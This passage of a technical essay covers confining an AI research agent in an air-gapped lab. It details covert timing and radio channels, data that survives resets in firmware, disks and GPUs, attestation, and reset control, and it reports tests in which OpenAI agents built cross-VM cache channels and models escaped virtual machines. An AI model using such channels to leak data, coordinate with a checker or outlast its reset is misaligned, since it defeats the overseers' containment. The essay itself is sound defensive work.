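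Shielding is the main alternative where there isn't enough space. A Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal that blocks radio waves, can be as small as a computer case or as large as a building. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop the leak they observed from a metre away. Shielding only the cables is less effective, since every video cable Sun and colleagues tested already had a metal layer. They accept that a shielded room would work but consider it too expensive for most organisations. The room also needs filters on its power lines, because a signal can leave through the wiring.

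Guri and colleagues claim in *ODINI* that magnetic signals can pass through a Faraday cage. The physics supports them, since ordinary metal shielding blocks slowly changing magnetic fields much less than radio waves, and a compass still works inside a cage. But the cage still blocks the faster radio channels, and the magnetic channel reached only 150 centimetres. If a sensor can get no closer than three metres to the computer, the field there is an eighth as strong as at 150 centimetres. A shielded room with some empty space around the machine therefore protects against both kinds of channel, and special magnetic alloys can weaken the field further at extra cost.

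Changes to the computer's own operation are less reliable. In Guri's tests, locking the processor at a low speed cut the signal from 35 to 15 decibels above the background noise, but did not remove it. Running random calculations at the same time can drown out a signal, but it takes processing power away from the research. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of processor use is prone to false alarms, because the workloads of many legitimate programs also rise and fall.

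## Timing channels through shared processors and storage

A program can receive a signal from another program on the same computer by measuring its own speed. It needs no antenna, whereas heat and radio signals require a receiver near the computer.

Owners run several programs on the same hardware because few programs keep it busy all the time. The operating system can give each program its own memory and files and stop it from reading those of other programs. But the programs still use the same chips, so when one uses them heavily, another may have to wait.

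*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) traces these delays to programs competing for parts that are limited in size or speed. A cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, is limited in size. If one program fills it, another has to fetch its own data from slower memory. The connection between the processor and the main memory is limited in speed, so heavy use by one program delays the rest. A program also waits longer for a file on disk while another is writing a lot of data.

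Delays on a connection last only while both programs are running. A cache stays full for a while after a program stops, so even programs that take turns on one processor can affect each other.

A program can send a message to a neighbour by deliberately varying its demands on shared hardware, because the neighbour can detect the resulting delays by timing its own work. The same delays also create side channels. Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack on a program that did nothing but decrypt a file repeatedly. A spy program running on a different core, a separate processing unit on the same chip, recorded timings that revealed a pattern that depended on the secret key.

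Caches are only one of the shared parts that can reveal information. *SCHERI* (2026), a paper on processor security, also considers branch predictors, which predict what a program will do next, and competition for the circuits that carry out instructions. Removing these shared parts would make computers slower.

Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, while small virtual machines each have their own, as The Stack, a technology news site, explained in August 2026. A separate kernel makes it harder for a program to break out, but virtual machines on one host still compete for the same hardware, so they don't eliminate timing channels.

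### How much a timing channel can carry

A channel's capacity, its highest reliable rate, depends on how fast the sender signals as well as on how often the receiver makes mistakes. Suppose that a sender chooses between two signals, such as a slow response and a normal one, and sends *r* of them per second. If the receiver misreads each signal with probability *p*, whichever signal it was and independently of the others, the capacity in bits per second is

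C = r(1 − H(p)).

H(p), the same function as in the earlier formula for a single reading, measures the uncertainty that errors cause. To approach this rate, the sender has to add extra bits that let the receiver correct errors. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* makes the same point about noisy channels in general.

A defender can add noise to a timing channel that carries, say, 100 signals per second by running unrelated work on the same machine, which makes the receiver's timings less accurate.

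| Signals misread | Capacity | Most in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 bits per second | 993 kilobytes |
| 30% | 12 bits per second | 128 kilobytes |
| 45% | 0.72 bits per second | 7.8 kilobytes |
| 49% | 0.029 bits per second | 312 bytes |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At a 49% error rate, the receiver barely does better than guessing, but 312 bytes is still enough for nine 256-bit keys. When the error rate *p* is close to one half, the capacity is roughly 2.9*r*(½ − *p*)², where *r* is the number of signals per second. Halving the receiver's advantage over guessing therefore cuts the capacity to about a quarter. A faster computer can offset some of that reduction by allowing more signals per second.

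In real systems, however, errors often come in bursts, and one signal may be easier to misread than the other. Ge and colleagues therefore measured how much information the receiver got from an average reading. In one test, two programs had separate sections of the cache but shared the operating system's kernel. The channel between them carried 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second.

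### How slow is slow enough?

The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria, classed a covert channel's rate as "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. The department didn't think a system should be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a terminal normally displayed it.

The department considered channels slower than one bit per second acceptable in most applications, because removing all of them could be very costly. It also wanted systems to be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds, wherever possible. A channel carrying half a bit per second could therefore be acceptable and still need auditing.

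These thresholds look less strict over a 24-hour run. At one bit per second, a channel could leak 10.8 kilobytes in a day, enough for 337 cryptographic keys of 256 bits. Even a channel at the auditing threshold could leak 33. To prevent the leak of even one key, a laboratory would need a limit more than 300 times stricter than the Orange Book's acceptable rate. It makes more sense to set that limit in bits per run.

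The current US catalogue of security controls still includes a control for covert channels, SC-31. Under this control, which CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces, organisations identify possible storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. But SC-31 is not in the catalogue's standard sets for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an organisation could follow even the strictest set without doing this analysis.

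Limiting how many bits leak may not limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts that a channel's capacity and the number of messages put an upper bound on how much information leaks, but a sender that understands the data can choose to leak the most damaging part. For example, a sender needs only one bit to tell a rival company whether a secret drug trial succeeded.

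Schroeder de Witt argues that a capacity limit shows that harm is limited only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender isn't choosing strategically, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to convey even that fact. A lack of shared knowledge gives some protection when the receiver is a stranger, who wouldn't know what question a single bit answered, but much less when sender and receiver are copies of the same model.

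The argument is theoretical, and it is weak when the harm depends on a large amount of data, such as a whole model. But for yes-or-no secrets, a laboratory has good reason to remove the channel rather than just slow it down.

### OpenAI's test of isolated virtual machines

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had asked to test containment had exchanged test data between separate virtual machines through shared hardware, according to 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026). Most of the channels the agents found were slow and difficult to use. In most tests, researchers told the agents where to look or gave them a communication protocol, but in one test they provided only a broad list of weaknesses.

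虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave the agents source code and details of the system's configuration. The company has since added monitoring for attempts to communicate this way.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* points out that computer scientists had already moved data between virtual machines in the cloud through shared hardware. The new finding was that AI agents could do it too. The agents were following instructions, so the tests are weak evidence of whether an agent would try this unprompted. But the test that gave agents only a broad list suggests that a laboratory shouldn't rely on agents needing a ready-made protocol. Neither Chinese report gives the channels' speeds, so the channels are hard to compare with the Orange Book's thresholds.

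### Dedicated hardware and partitioned caches

The simplest defence is a dedicated host, a computer that runs only one customer's or one agent's work. If the agent has the processor, memory and disks to itself, no other customer's or agent's programs can time them. A dedicated processor is not enough if the agent's files are on a storage system that other programs also use.

Dedicating processors leaves some hardware idle. Ge and colleagues considered this approach unrealistic for public clouds, whose business depends on using each machine as fully as possible. A small laboratory with one agent may find idle hardware easier to accept, particularly if it has already bought a separate machine to create the air gap.

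When programs have to share a processor, the operating system can divide its larger caches so that each program uses only its own section. In the decryption experiment, this stopped the spy program from detecting any of its neighbour's activity. Each program has less cache as a result, but on the Arm processor Ge and colleagues tested, most benchmark programs ran less than 1% slower. The worst affected ran 6.5% slower with half the cache and 2.5% slower with three-quarters.

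The operating system usually can't partition the smallest caches and the branch predictors, which are inside each core. If programs take turns on a core, the operating system has to clear these parts every time it switches programs.

### Time protection

Ge and colleagues combined partitioning and clearing into a set of measures they called time protection. Operating systems already provide memory protection, which stops one program from reading another's data. Time protection is meant to stop one program from affecting another's speed.

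The researchers added it to seL4, a small kernel mathematically proven to keep programs' data apart. They gave each group of programs its own section of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel. Whenever the system switched programs, it cleared the state inside the core. It also made every switch take the same amount of time, because clearing a cache takes longer when it contains more modified data, and another program could measure the difference.

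In the shared-kernel test, time protection reduced the leak from 0.79 bits per reading to 0.0006. The researchers counted anything below 0.001 bits as closed or negligible. That threshold may be too high for a long run, because at 500 readings per second, 0.0006 bits per reading would add up to about 3.2 kilobytes in 24 hours, enough for roughly 100 keys. An estimate this small is uncertain, but it was above the level that their statistical test would attribute to noise alone.

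Time protection effectively closed every channel tested on the Arm chip, but one channel on the Intel chip still leaked about 0.05 bits per reading. The suspected cause was the prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it. Turning off the data prefetcher cut the leak to 0.0064 bits per reading.

The protection had little effect on speed. Clearing the smallest caches on the Intel chip took at most 27 microseconds, while clearing all of its caches took about half a millisecond. Systems typically switch between programs every 10 to 100 milliseconds, so clearing only the smallest caches adds well under 1% to the running time. With all the measures in place, the worst-affected benchmark ran 5.5% slower. One program on the Arm chip ran faster, because the other program sharing the chip could no longer push its data out of the cache.

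Where deliberate leaks were a concern, Ge and colleagues assumed that programs from different groups never ran at the same moment, even on different cores. Otherwise the programs could signal to each other through their shared connection to main memory, and the researchers thought current hardware probably couldn't prevent this. Following this rule on a server with dozens of cores could leave many of them idle. The researchers tested only one Intel and one Arm processor, and no GPUs, which do most of the calculation for large AI models.

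Later work has focused on the hardware. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) used a processor core with a public design because Intel and Arm chips lacked the functions that full time protection needs. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out to replace measurements with mathematical proof. That would be a major advance, since tests cannot show that no leak exists. But the approach assumes that the hardware can clear selected data from its shared caches on command. The paper also notes that mainstream processors contain some state that no available instruction can reset, and that time protection does not cover channels through components outside the processor chip, such as memory controllers.

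Adding defences can also create new problems. In *Shield Bash*, Ramkrishnan and McCamant (2025) simulated a processor with two protections against different timing attacks. One protection brought information into the core, where the other could no longer hide it, which opened a new covert channel. They proposed two fixes, which slowed their benchmark programs by less than 32% on average. A laboratory therefore needs to test its defences together.

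If a channel remains, the defender can limit how long it can be used. *HPCCFA* (2026), which concerns programs in protected areas of a processor, suggests checking a program's behaviour at regular intervals to limit how much a hijacked program could leak before detection, rather than trying to prevent covert channels. If a check every minute reliably caught the leak, the program could send only 1/1,440 of what it could send in a day. However, the check may miss a program that signals through its workload, because the program may appear to be doing ordinary work.

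### Coarse clocks and deterministic execution

A timing channel also needs a receiver that can measure time. Operators can give programs a coarse clock, one that updates too rarely to show small delays. In the capacity formula, this lowers *r*, raises *p* or does both.

Removing every substitute for a clock is difficult because a program may be able to estimate time from any activity that continues at a fairly steady pace. Ge and colleagues concluded that denying attackers access to real time is feasible only in extremely constrained settings. They also described StopWatch, a system that runs three copies of a program and uses the median of their timings for events visible from outside. This reduces the effect of one neighbour's interference but greatly reduces performance.

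Deterministic execution goes further by making a program go through the same steps and produce the same result from the same inputs, however busy the computer is. Any "time" the program can read is virtual, such as a count of its own completed steps. If a neighbour slows the machine down, the program finishes later but cannot detect the delay. Ge and colleagues cite Determinator, an experimental system designed for clouds, as an example.

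This protection is hard to provide for an AI agent. Large models' calculations run in parallel on many processor cores or GPUs, and the order in which these finish can vary. Computers round the results of many additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Operators can fix the order, but some processors may then have to wait for others. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so operators would have to fix the random numbers in advance.

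Some research also needs a real clock. An agent trying to make a program faster has to know how long the program takes to run. Staff could run the timing tests separately and return rounded results, but that would slow down the work.

### Controlling what a program can receive

The blog post *Side-channels* argues that it is much easier to stop information from entering a computation than from leaving it. An outsider can use any physical instrument to study a computer, which can't avoid giving off heat and other signals. A program running on the computer has no such instruments. If the program is deterministic and the hardware runs it correctly, everything it calculates depends only on the inputs its operators provide.

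Let *x* stand for all of those inputs and *e* for everything else in the surroundings, including the neighbouring programs. After any number of steps, the program's state is a function F(*x*) that does not depend on *e*. The program would therefore be in the same state in two rooms with the same *x* but different *e*, so it could not tell the rooms apart.

The post concludes from this, ambitiously, that developers could prevent a specialised AI from learning particular facts about subjects such as virology or human psychology if they excluded those facts, and anything that implied them, from its data. A system that learns Go only by playing against itself comes close to meeting that condition, but a research agent with a library of scientific papers doesn't, because the library contains a great deal about the world. A more limited conclusion still applies to the agent, that a neighbouring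 program couldn't add anything to what the library already contains.

This conclusion depends on the hardware working correctly. Commenters on the post objected that cosmic rays and heat cause errors, and that a program might learn something from them. The post's author replied that memory in large computing clusters has 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about one to three million device-hours. At those rates, the expected number of faults over the whole run would be between 0.0002 and 0.06, which makes random faults a poor source of information.

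Hardware flaws are a more serious objection. A program's own activity can cause some memory errors, so not all of them are random. One commenter suggested that a program might use such errors as a crude timer, but hadn't shown that this would work. Still, the argument requires the computation to be perfectly deterministic, and few people can be sure of that on a modern processor with undiscovered faults.

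The author accepted that ordinary sandboxes are not fully deterministic and that GPUs would take extra work. Blockchain programs provide some evidence that strict determinism is practical, since many computers must independently reach the same result, but these programs are far smaller than AI models. The author expected no noticeable loss of speed for machine learning compared with current best practice, but gave no measurements.

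Even if all the assumptions hold, this approach protects only the program that runs deterministically. It could stop an isolated agent from receiving messages from its neighbours, but the agent could still send messages to a neighbour with a clock. To prevent a leak, the operators would have to make the neighbour deterministic as well. That is especially difficult if the neighbour has a network connection, because network traffic arrives at unpredictable times and provides a clock.

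### When the information can leave the building

All of these channels connect workloads that use the same hardware at the same time or in quick succession. In the example laboratory, the agent has sole use of the machine during its run, so no other workload can receive a message. Turning off the power between runs also clears the processor's caches, though other parts of the machine can keep traces.

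Timing channels are a greater concern for a laboratory that runs several agents side by side. If one agent checks another's work, the two could use a timing channel to coordinate their answers, even though staff gave them no way to communicate. This would make the check less useful, but the information would still be inside the building.

Information can leave through a timing channel only if one of the workloads can send data outside. No workload on an air-gapped machine has a network connection, so the approved export is the only way out. The danger is greater in an offline environment such as OpenAI's, where the surrounding infrastructure keeps some outside connections. Ge and colleagues didn't try to prevent deliberate leaks in public clouds, because customers' virtual machines can already communicate with the outside world.

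A laboratory can therefore greatly reduce the risk without finding every timing channel. Staff need to list every workload, including monitoring software, that shares a processor, memory or storage system with the agent, and move any with an outside connection to separate hardware.

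## What a reset erases from the machine, and how to check it

An agent with sole use of a machine has no other program there to signal to, but the next run could still find any data the reset missed. Engineers use the term data remanence for data that stays in hardware after it is deleted or the power is switched off.

A trace can carry information between runs only if one run can write it and a later one can read it. Both depend largely on the agent's permissions. Operators often give an agent administrator rights inside its container or virtual machine so that it can install software. Administrator rights on the physical machine are much more powerful because they can let a program alter the operating system and sometimes the firmware, the software stored inside devices such as disks and network cards. An agent rarely needs this access for research.

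### Six levels of reset

Resets range from ending a conversation to replacing the computer. Deeper resets generally clear more but take more time or money. In the table, "administrator rights" means rights on the physical machine.

| Reset | What it clears | What it can leave | Could an agent without administrator rights write there? | Could a later run read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation | The model's working text | Files and running programs | Yes | Yes |
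| Deleting the container | The container's own files and programs | Folders shared with the host, old disk contents | Yes | Shared folders, yes; old disk contents, normally no |
| Restoring the virtual machine | The simulated disk and memory | The host's disk, memory in real devices | In a graphics card, yes | Sometimes |
| Reinstalling the operating system | Files on the system disk | Other disks, spare areas of the same disk, firmware | Disks, sometimes; firmware, normally no | Other disks, yes; the rest, rarely |
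| Rewriting firmware | Code in the devices that staff rewrite | Devices they miss, stored settings, logs | Normally no | Usually only with administrator rights |
| Replacing hardware | Everything in the parts removed | Anything in the parts kept | Depends on the part | Depends on the part |

After a conversation ends, a program that the agent started in the background may keep running, and the next conversation can open any file the agent saved. Deleting the container stops the program and erases the files, except those saved to a connected folder on the host computer. Operators often connect such a folder so that work survives a crash.

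A virtual machine is easier to restore completely because its disk and memory are files on the host. Staff save a copy, called a snapshot, and restore it after each run. The snapshot must predate the agent's first action. If staff install an update after a run and then take a new snapshot, they may save the agent's changes along with the update. A snapshot covers only simulated hardware. Virtual machines for AI work often control a real graphics card directly, and restoring the snapshot does not necessarily clear the card's memory.

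Replacing hardware is the surest reset, but few laboratories could afford to do it every day. Disks are cheap enough to replace fairly often, but graphics cards usually cost the most and are likely to stay in the machine. Replacement parts also need checking, particularly if they are second-hand.

### Leftovers in memory

Ordinary computer memory loses its contents without power, but not immediately. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman and colleagues cut the power to several computers and measured how quickly the memory decayed. At room temperature, the contents lasted several seconds. When the researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, 0.17% had changed.

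An agent can leave data in memory without special rights, as any program can. But a later run would find that data hard to read, because operating systems normally fill memory with zeros before giving it to a new program. The cooling experiments concern a thief who can open the case. For a laboratory worried only about the next run, a few minutes without power and an overwrite at startup should be enough.

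Graphics processors have not always cleared their memory between programs. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes tests of local memory, a small, fast working area inside the processor. One program repeatedly filled this area with recognisable values while another user's program read it without first writing anything there. On affected chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, the second program recovered the first one's values. One AMD card leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time a program ran on it, which came to about 181 megabytes while a language model with seven billion weights produced a single answer. That was enough to reconstruct the answer.

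This is one of the few leftovers that an agent without administrator rights could both write and read. Both programs needed only ordinary access to the graphics processor, which AI research usually requires. Even 5.5 megabytes is 55 times the example laboratory's export limit. But the two programs ran at almost the same time, and the information would not survive a complete loss of power, so a laboratory with one agent can close this route by cutting the power between runs. If agents take turns without a restart, the graphics processor's driver has to clear the memory between turns.

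Cloud services have had a similar problem with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) examined the memory attached to these chips on a public research testbed. After the testbed reassigned a chip, the next user could read the previous user's data. Amazon's FPGA service explicitly clears this memory, so operators can fix the problem by changing how they manage the chips.

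### Firmware and the management controller

Firmware is a more serious concern because it survives both power loss and installing a new operating system. The firmware in a server's management controller is especially powerful. This controller is a small computer on the main circuit board that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely, and it has its own processor, memory, storage and operating system.

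The security company Eclypsium tested whether a change to this controller could pass from one cloud customer to the next. IBM's SoftLayer service rented out whole physical servers and prepared each one for reuse when a customer returned it. The researchers rented a server and recorded its serial number. They changed one bit of a comment in the controller's firmware, which didn't affect how the controller worked, and added an administrator account. They then returned the server and rented others from a different account until they got the same one back.

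IBM's process had removed the extra account but left the changed bit, the controller's logs and its main password. The bit was only a marker, but its survival meant that IBM had not rewritten the firmware, so a malicious change could have survived too. Eclypsium named the flaw Cloudborne and published its findings in February 2019.

IBM called the problem low severity, while Eclypsium rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. IBM said it had begun rewriting the firmware between customers, but Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access on the morning of 26 February.

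The researchers chose a data centre with few servers of that type to improve their chances of getting the same one again. An agent in the example laboratory wouldn't need to improve its chances, because the next run always uses the same server. It would still need access to the controller's firmware. Every SoftLayer customer had that access through administrator rights over the whole server, but an agent confined to a virtual machine normally doesn't.

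*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains why ordinary repairs miss these controllers. Reinstalling the operating system changes only the server's disk, and even replacing the disk doesn't affect the separate chip that stores the controller's firmware, settings and accounts. Upgrading the firmware is not always enough either. iLOBleed, malware that researchers described in 2021, faked the upgrade of the controller it had infected and stayed in place.

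Moore's project confirmed 123 findings and produced draft warnings about products from eight manufacturers. It used 38 billion language-model tokens in a month, so a capable research agent might be able to find such flaws too. Attackers have already exploited some flaws of this kind. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in a widely used type of controller firmware, with the maximum severity score of 10, to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

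According to Moore, an attack that starts on the server usually requires administrator rights there, so the main defence is to withhold those rights from the agent. The controller keeps running when the server is shut down, so staff who want to stop it between runs should also disconnect the mains cable. This does not erase the controller's stored firmware.

The controller can also break the air gap. Many controllers have their own network port, and others share the server's. Moore's internet survey found 83,659 controllers that anyone could contact. A laboratory therefore has to leave the management port unplugged or connect it only to equipment inside the air gap.

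### Heat and wear

Some traces are changes in the hardware itself. Tian and Szefer (2019) demonstrated one with FPGAs in servers at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. One user either heated a chip by giving it work or left it cool, and the next user measured the difference. Each chip could carry one bit per handover. Letting the chips cool removes the trace.

Transistor wear lasts longer, and it occurs when a transistor holds the same value for a long time, which slightly shifts its electrical properties. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and Weng (2023) showed that a later user of a cloud FPGA could measure this change and recover data that the cloud service had already removed. They recovered information that an earlier user had loaded while a program was running, and secret details of an encrypted circuit design sold on Amazon's marketplace.

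The person reading the data had to know the physical layout of the earlier design, but not the secret values in it. That requirement would seriously hinder a stranger, but much less so two runs that work from the same files. An agent allowed to program an FPGA could write and read such traces without administrator rights on the host, because users of the chip normally choose its circuits. Neither study shows that a program could do the same on an ordinary processor or graphics card, whose circuits it cannot rearrange.

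A laboratory can avoid both problems by not giving the agent an FPGA. If the research needs one, staff can rotate several chips so each has time to recover, although Drewes and colleagues' results suggest cooling alone is not enough.

### Erasing disks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on erasing storage, SP 800-88. Revision 2 replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. The draft of that revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), describes three methods. Clearing overwrites everything a user can normally reach. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable. Destruction prevents both recovery and reuse.

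Clearing works poorly on solid-state drives, which keep spare capacity and move data around to spread wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, only 900 of which the user can reach. The other 124 gigabytes, more than a million times the size of the example laboratory's export, may also contain the user's data, and ordinary overwriting can miss it.

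However, a later run would normally have trouble reading the hidden part. It has to use the same commands as any other program, and clearing is meant to protect against reads made with those commands. The hidden data matters more if an agent can alter the drive's firmware or if someone takes the drive out of the building.

Purging is still the better choice because it can be very quick. In cryptographic erasure, the drive encrypts everything it stores, and staff erase the key instead of the data, which typically takes a fraction of a second. This method works only if encryption was on before the drive received any sensitive data and no copy of the key remains. The agent must therefore never be able to read the key, because it could save the key's 32 bytes somewhere the reset doesn't reach.

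Checking that the erase worked is harder. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls reading every physical block the most reliable way to confirm that a flash memory chip is empty, but rejects it as far too slow and expensive. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend checking that the erasing tool finished without errors, and consider detailed sampling of the contents unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. Staff must then trust that the manufacturer implemented the erase command correctly. NIST's announcement of the final version lists this trust among the subjects added.

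A laboratory can also test a reset as Eclypsium did, by leaving a harmless marker beforehand and looking for it afterwards. This would catch a failed command or a forgotten disk, but it would not find data in areas that the drive hides. Before buying equipment, staff can ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists each type of memory in a product and whether it keeps its contents without power. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that these statements are hard to compare because manufacturers write them differently.

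### Checking what the machine has started

Erasing the disk doesn't show that the machine will start with the right software. To check this, a laboratory can use attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine has started. Attestation relies on a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system depends on but can't check. This is often a small piece of code that runs first and can't be changed after manufacture.

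The machine then starts in stages, with each piece of software loading the next. In secure boot, every stage checks the next one's digital signature before running it, as Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains. The hardware root of trust checks the first firmware, and the checks continue up to the core of the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the machine can stop starting up.

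Measured boot keeps a record instead. Before each stage runs, the previous one calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The machine adds that fingerprint to a register in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). If *R* is the value in the register and *s* is the next piece of software, the update is

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(s)),

where H calculates the hash and ‖ joins two pieces of data together. The final value depends on every piece of software and on the order in which they ran. A malicious program that starts late can add another fingerprint, but it can't work out what to add to make the register look clean. The register returns to its initial value only when the machine restarts.

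During attestation, a separate computer called the verifier sends the TPM a new random number. The TPM signs this number together with the register's value, using a secret key that stays inside the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with one that staff recorded from a clean machine. The random number prevents malicious software from replaying an old answer. In an air-gapped laboratory, the verifier can be a small computer that the agent never uses, kept in the same room.

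Attestation would have caught Eclypsium's changed bit only if the measurements had included the management controller. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft of another NIST standard, says that a modern computer may contain tens or even hundreds of small processors with their own firmware. They can be in disks, graphics cards, network cards, power supplies and fans. A clean attestation result covers only the devices that the machine measured.

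The result also describes only how the machine started. If a program takes over the operating system an hour later, the register may still show a normal start. Old software with a known flaw can also pass if its fingerprint is on the verifier's list.

Attestation identifies software but doesn't detect leftover data, which is its main weakness against persistence. A note on a second disk doesn't change the operating system's fingerprint, so the machine can pass the check and the agent can still read the note in its next run. Staff therefore have to erase the storage as well as verify the software at startup.

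They also need to know that the parts are genuine. NIST's guidance, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022), describes how an organisation can check that its computers contain the expected components.

### Repairing firmware

Under NIST's firmware standard, SP 800-193 (Regenscheid, 2018), a device should block unauthorised changes to its firmware, detect any that occur, and restore a good version. Devices usually block these changes by accepting only updates with a valid digital signature. They can restore firmware by loading a backup from a separate chip.

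Some devices are too simple to do all this alone, so the 2017 draft allows another device to help them if the helper itself meets the standard. The draft also warns that recovery can fail to solve the problem, because an attacker can break in again if the backup has the same flaw they used before. Overwriting the firmware may also destroy evidence of what happened, so a laboratory that finds an unexpected change should copy the firmware before replacing it.

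The standard is mainly about keeping computers working after a destructive attack, so it leaves gaps for a laboratory worried about messages passing between runs. The draft covers only firmware code and "critical data", the settings a device needs to work securely. It excludes other stored data, such as the asset tag, a label that some computers display when they start. The draft's example, "Property of NIST", is 16 characters long, and a label twice that length could hold a 256-bit key.

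An agent would normally need administrator rights to change such a label, but a later run might be able to read it with fewer rights. After every run, staff can compare all the settings they can read against a saved copy, or rewrite them whether or not they have changed. Neither method covers settings that a device doesn't let staff read or change.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure gives more direct evidence that a device's memory has been erased. Perito and Tsudik proposed this procedure in 2010. A trusted verifier makes the device fill its memory with new data. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) gives a definition based on theirs, under which the procedure can succeed only if, at some moment, the verifier and the device held the same data and that data was as large as all of the device's writable memory.

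In the simplest version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory and then asks for it back. If the device secretly keeps *k* bits of old information, it has no room for *k* bits of the random data and must guess them, so its chance of returning everything correctly is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A device that kept a 256-bit key would almost certainly fail.

A single retained bit is harder to rule out, because the device could keep it and still pass half the time. Each repeat with new random data halves that chance, so after 20 rounds it is about one in a million. For a server with one terabyte of memory and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, each round would take about 27 minutes, and all 20 nearly nine hours. One round per reset is practical for the example laboratory, but 20 would take up much of the next day.

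Other versions reduce communication by giving the device a calculation that requires its whole memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several of them. One erases all of the memory and has a formal security proof. Another needs less computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory, so it would be of little use for a reset.

A device can pass any of these checks without erasing anything if another computer stores the data or does the calculation for it. Most designs therefore assume that the device is isolated. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that three new procedures remain secure when an outside helper exists, provided that communication with the helper is relatively slow.

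An air gap rules out a helper on the internet, but parts of the server itself could act as helpers. The management controller and the graphics card each have separate memory and fast connections to the rest of the server, so Bursuc and colleagues' assumption of slow communication may not hold. The verifier would have to include every such memory in the test, which would first require a complete list of them. Lampson had the same difficulty listing covert channels in 1973.

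The procedure is therefore more practical for a small device with a known amount of memory than for a whole server. It could still be useful for testing individual parts, such as a graphics card that staff have moved to a clean test machine.

### Keeping the reset out of the agent's reach

None of these checks is reliable if the agent can influence the system that performs them. An agent that controlled the reset could skip a disk or restore a snapshot containing its own files. The agent must therefore have no access to the reset controller, the clean software images, or the list of expected fingerprints.

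Software on the same machine is a poor choice for this job because AI models can escape from virtual machines. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that models did so in tests in 2026. Restoring the virtual machine after an escape would not undo any changes to the host. Trail of Bits still recommends a fresh environment for each use and limits on how long agents can operate.

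The server's own management controller could also run the reset, since it can restart the server and reinstall its software, but an agent that gained administrator rights might then control its own reset. Moore found that on some servers, a program with those rights can manage the controller without a separate password.

A separate computer that starts each reset is safer if the agent has no way to send it commands. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. A laboratory could likewise arrange its reset so that taking over the agent's machine would not give access to the computer that starts the reset.

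Some steps can require a person. The draft firmware standard describes physical buttons and switches on the circuit board that malicious software can't operate, so using them confirms that someone is present. In the example laboratory, staff come in after every run to collect the export. They could unplug the server, wait a few minutes and start it from a read-only disk kept in a locked cupboard. Software on that disk could erase the server's drives and reload the clean software before the verifier checks the new start. The procedure might take less than an hour, but it would be much harder to repeat by hand across thousands of servers.

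## Memory kept outside the machine: shared services, saved files and training

Even if staff at the example laboratory restore the server to exactly yesterday's starting state, the next run may not start clean, because it also needs software, data and a model, any of which an earlier run may have changed.

People set up package stores, logs and project folders to keep data, whereas firmware and the spare areas of a disk keep old data by accident. A reset that leaves the stores, logs and folders alone is therefore working as planned. An agent can often write to them without administrator rights, and a later agent can read them with ordinary commands.

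| Place | What one run could leave there | How a later run could receive it | Why staff keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package store | Uploaded files, traces of requests | Installing software from the same store | Agents can add software when they need it |
| Cache | Copies of whatever the agent requested | Requesting files through the same service | Repeated requests are faster |
| Logs | Any text the agent printed | Reading them to find out why a run failed | Staff need them to investigate problems |
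| Notes and saved work | Plans, results, instructions | Opening the project folder | Long projects can continue the next day |
| Code repository | Programs, comments, a history of changes | Continuing work on the same program | Staff can trace and undo changes |
| Earlier exports | Wording, figures, data | Reading the laboratory's library | Research builds on earlier results |
| Model weights | Habits learned in training | Using the model at all | Training improves the model |

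The export limit doesn't apply to most of these places, and exports themselves accumulate. If staff added every 100-kilobyte export to the library, a run that started a year later could read up to 36.5 megabytes of work from earlier runs.

### The message board at OpenAI

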